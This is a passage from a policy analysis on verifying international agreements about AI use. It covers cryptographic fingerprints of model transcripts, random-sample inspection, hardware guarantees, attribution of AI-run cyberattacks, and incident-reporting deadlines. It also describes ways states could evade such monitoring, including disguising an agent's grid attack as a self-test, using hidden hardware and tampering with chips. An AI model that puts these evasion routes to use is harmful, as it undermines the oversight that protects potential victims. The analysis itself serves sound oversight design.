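3. The inspectors check whether A's account is true and complies with the rule.
4. The other members impose a penalty if it doesn't.

A company monitoring its own service can check a request and block it within seconds. Anthropic already screens every request this way, on computers it trusts. Harack and colleagues think that checking compliance with inference rules in real time may be infeasible at scale for an international agreement. A government checking a rival also needs proof that the rival really ran the check, on the model it declared, and most ways of proving this are many times slower than inference itself. Running the check on the rival's computers would also put the government's secret tests on the rival's hardware.

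States may also have political reasons to delay checks. An inspected state would prefer a long delay, so that any military secrets that leak during the check are out of date, while the inspectors want a short one, so that a violation can't continue for long. Members could start with a delay of, say, a year and gradually shorten it.

### A commitment scheme, step by step

The second moment relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. A mathematical procedure called a hash function calculates this string, or fingerprint, from the record. Changing one word of the record produces a different fingerprint, and it is extremely difficult to construct another record with the same one. One of the schemes that Harack and colleagues outline would work roughly like this for the ban on grid attacks:

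1. Inspectors examine the hardware in A's data centre and help to install devices that see all the traffic between its computers.
2. Whenever a model responds, the system saves a transcript, including which model ran, what it received and what it produced. It also calculates the transcript's fingerprint.
3. A gives the inspectors the fingerprint and keeps the transcript secret.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random.
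5. A sends the matching transcripts in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and secured together. A computer there recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that A has not altered the transcripts.
6. A program checks the transcripts for attacks on foreign grids. The inspectors learn only the result, and the computer deletes the transcripts.

A must hand over the fingerprints before the inspectors choose which transcripts to read, because if it knew their choices in advance, it could make sure that those transcripts were innocent. Once it has handed over the fingerprints, it can't rewrite anything without detection. It could still refuse to produce a transcript, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation.

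How well random sampling works depends on how many of the transcripts contain part of the violation. The percentages in this table assume that the program recognises every forbidden exchange it reads.

| Forbidden exchanges | Chance of finding at least one in a 1% sample | In a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An agent that breaks into a power grid may need hundreds of exchanges with the model, so checking even a small sample of them would probably expose it. But a single answer that helped someone make a pathogen more dangerous would escape a 1% sample 99 times out of 100. Harack and colleagues warn that a small amount of use may be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, in which case inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use. For such violations, sampling loses most of its advantage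 in cost and privacy.

More fundamentally, Harack and colleagues don't consider the scheme sufficient by itself when a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because data can then enter and leave without the inspectors understanding what it means. An agent attacking a foreign grid would use the internet constantly. A's operators could tell the agent that it was testing A's own grid, then forward its commands to a substation abroad. The transcript would be genuine but look innocent. Inspectors would need to compare it with evidence from the victim's network, as in an ordinary investigation.

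### Proposals for trustworthy records

A fingerprint proves that A hasn't changed a transcript, but not that A has recorded everything. To check that the records are complete, inspectors have to know what hardware A has and be confident that nobody has tampered with it. Three proposals approach this problem differently.

*Scher and Thiergart* emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the AI chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. These steps would track where the chips are, but not what they are used for. To check their use, inspectors could repeat some of the declared work on trusted computers and compare the results, but most of the more technical methods would need years of research.

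*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but they fail if everyone who knows about a violation is loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

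*Hardware-enabled guarantees* would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next, so one device could both keep records and block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie describe how rival states might come to trust the device by designing it together, stationing observers in the factories and taking random devices apart. Testing one device in a thousand would give the states a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

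| Proposal | Delay before a check | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's inspections | Until the next visit, unless cameras show chips leaving | High, since foreigners enter the buildings | Could begin immediately |
| Baker and colleagues' hardware layers | Depends on how soon inspectors analyse the data | Lower, if the analysis stays confidential | Needs substantial research and new infrastructure |
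| Baker and colleagues' personnel layers | Until someone talks or a spy finds out | High, since staff know other secrets | Needs little preparation |
| Aarne and Petrie's guarantees | None if the processor blocks the use | Low in daily use, but production needs close oversight | Unproven; Scher and Thiergart thought one version possible in under two years |

The least intrusive methods are mostly the least ready. Devices outside the chip could be ready soonest. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them after several months of focused work. They expect new features inside chips to take years, because the new chips would have to replace existing ones. In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

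All three proposals suit limits on AI development better than bans on particular uses. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain available, and argue that the most powerful models are the greater danger. But the attackers in Taiwan ran at most eight agents at once. A government planning an attack of that size would need little hardware and could keep it in an ordinary office building that inspectors would have no reason to visit. Even on registered hardware, breaking a rule on use would require tampering with only a few chips, rather than the many needed to train a large model illegally.

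### What records add to attribution

With stored records, investigators can search a known operator's activity for forbidden acts, whereas after a cyberattack they start with the damage and have to find out who caused it. If A ran its agent in a declared data centre, investigators who found the agent there would immediately know that it was A's.

This would make the biggest difference for quiet violations. If the victim notices only 30% of the agents that get into its grid and stay inactive, then at the rates used earlier for naming A and persuading allies, A's chance of punishment is 20%. The expected punishment after a year is 4.9, too little to deter an act worth 10. If the agent had 500 exchanges in a declared data centre and inspectors sampled 1% of the transcripts every quarter, they would find the violation 99% of the time. Even if allies still acted in only five cases out of six,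 the expected punishment would be almost 24.

Records would also help after a blackout. Investigators could ask the neutral data centre to check everything A's models did that week, rather than a random sample. Within days, the check could show that A had used AI, which evidence from the victim's network often can't. Allies could trust the result without seeing anyone's intelligence sources, but they would still need time to agree on a penalty.

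Ordinary provider records can serve the same purpose if investigators ask for them in time. Dream published its report on the Taiwan attack five to six weeks after the attack began, and by then most of the records would have been deleted under a 30-day retention policy. US agencies can ask a provider to preserve data for 90 days while they seek legal authority to see it, but this doesn't recover data already deleted. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, so investigators could learn that one of these accounts had triggered a classifier, but not what the user had asked.

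Records can clear a suspect as well. If two states are suspected and one can show that none of its models accessed the victim's grid, the victim is less likely to punish the wrong one. But this works only if inspectors know about all of that state's hardware. Otherwise a guilty state could attack from a hidden computer and offer the clean records from its declared data centres as an alibi. The victim would then be less certain of that state's guilt than if the state had kept no records.

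Even perfect records can't prevent the first harm. If inspectors check transcripts every three months, the average violation will be about six weeks old when they begin. Most official attributions of cyber operations take much longer, but six weeks is still too late to stop a pathogen or an attack that wins a war overnight.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities within a fixed time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A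 voluntary code of practice, which many of these developers have signed, sets an initial deadline of two days when a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These deadlines are much shorter than the seven months governments typically take to name a culprit, but they start only when the developer learns of the incident, so the law doesn't shorten the weeks or months before anyone notices. A report also doesn't have to identify who was responsible.

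The laws would miss many violations of an international agreement. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most of the AI-run data thefts described earlier would fall below that threshold. Reports also go to the developer's own regulators, who have no general duty to warn a foreign victim. A military that runs its own model is unlikely to report itself.

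An agreement could require members to pass reports on to the investigators and to order providers to preserve the relevant records. The order should take effect on the day the provider discovers the incident. If it took effect only when a report was filed 15 days later, a provider that keeps records for 30 days could already have deleted half of the records it had on the day of discovery.
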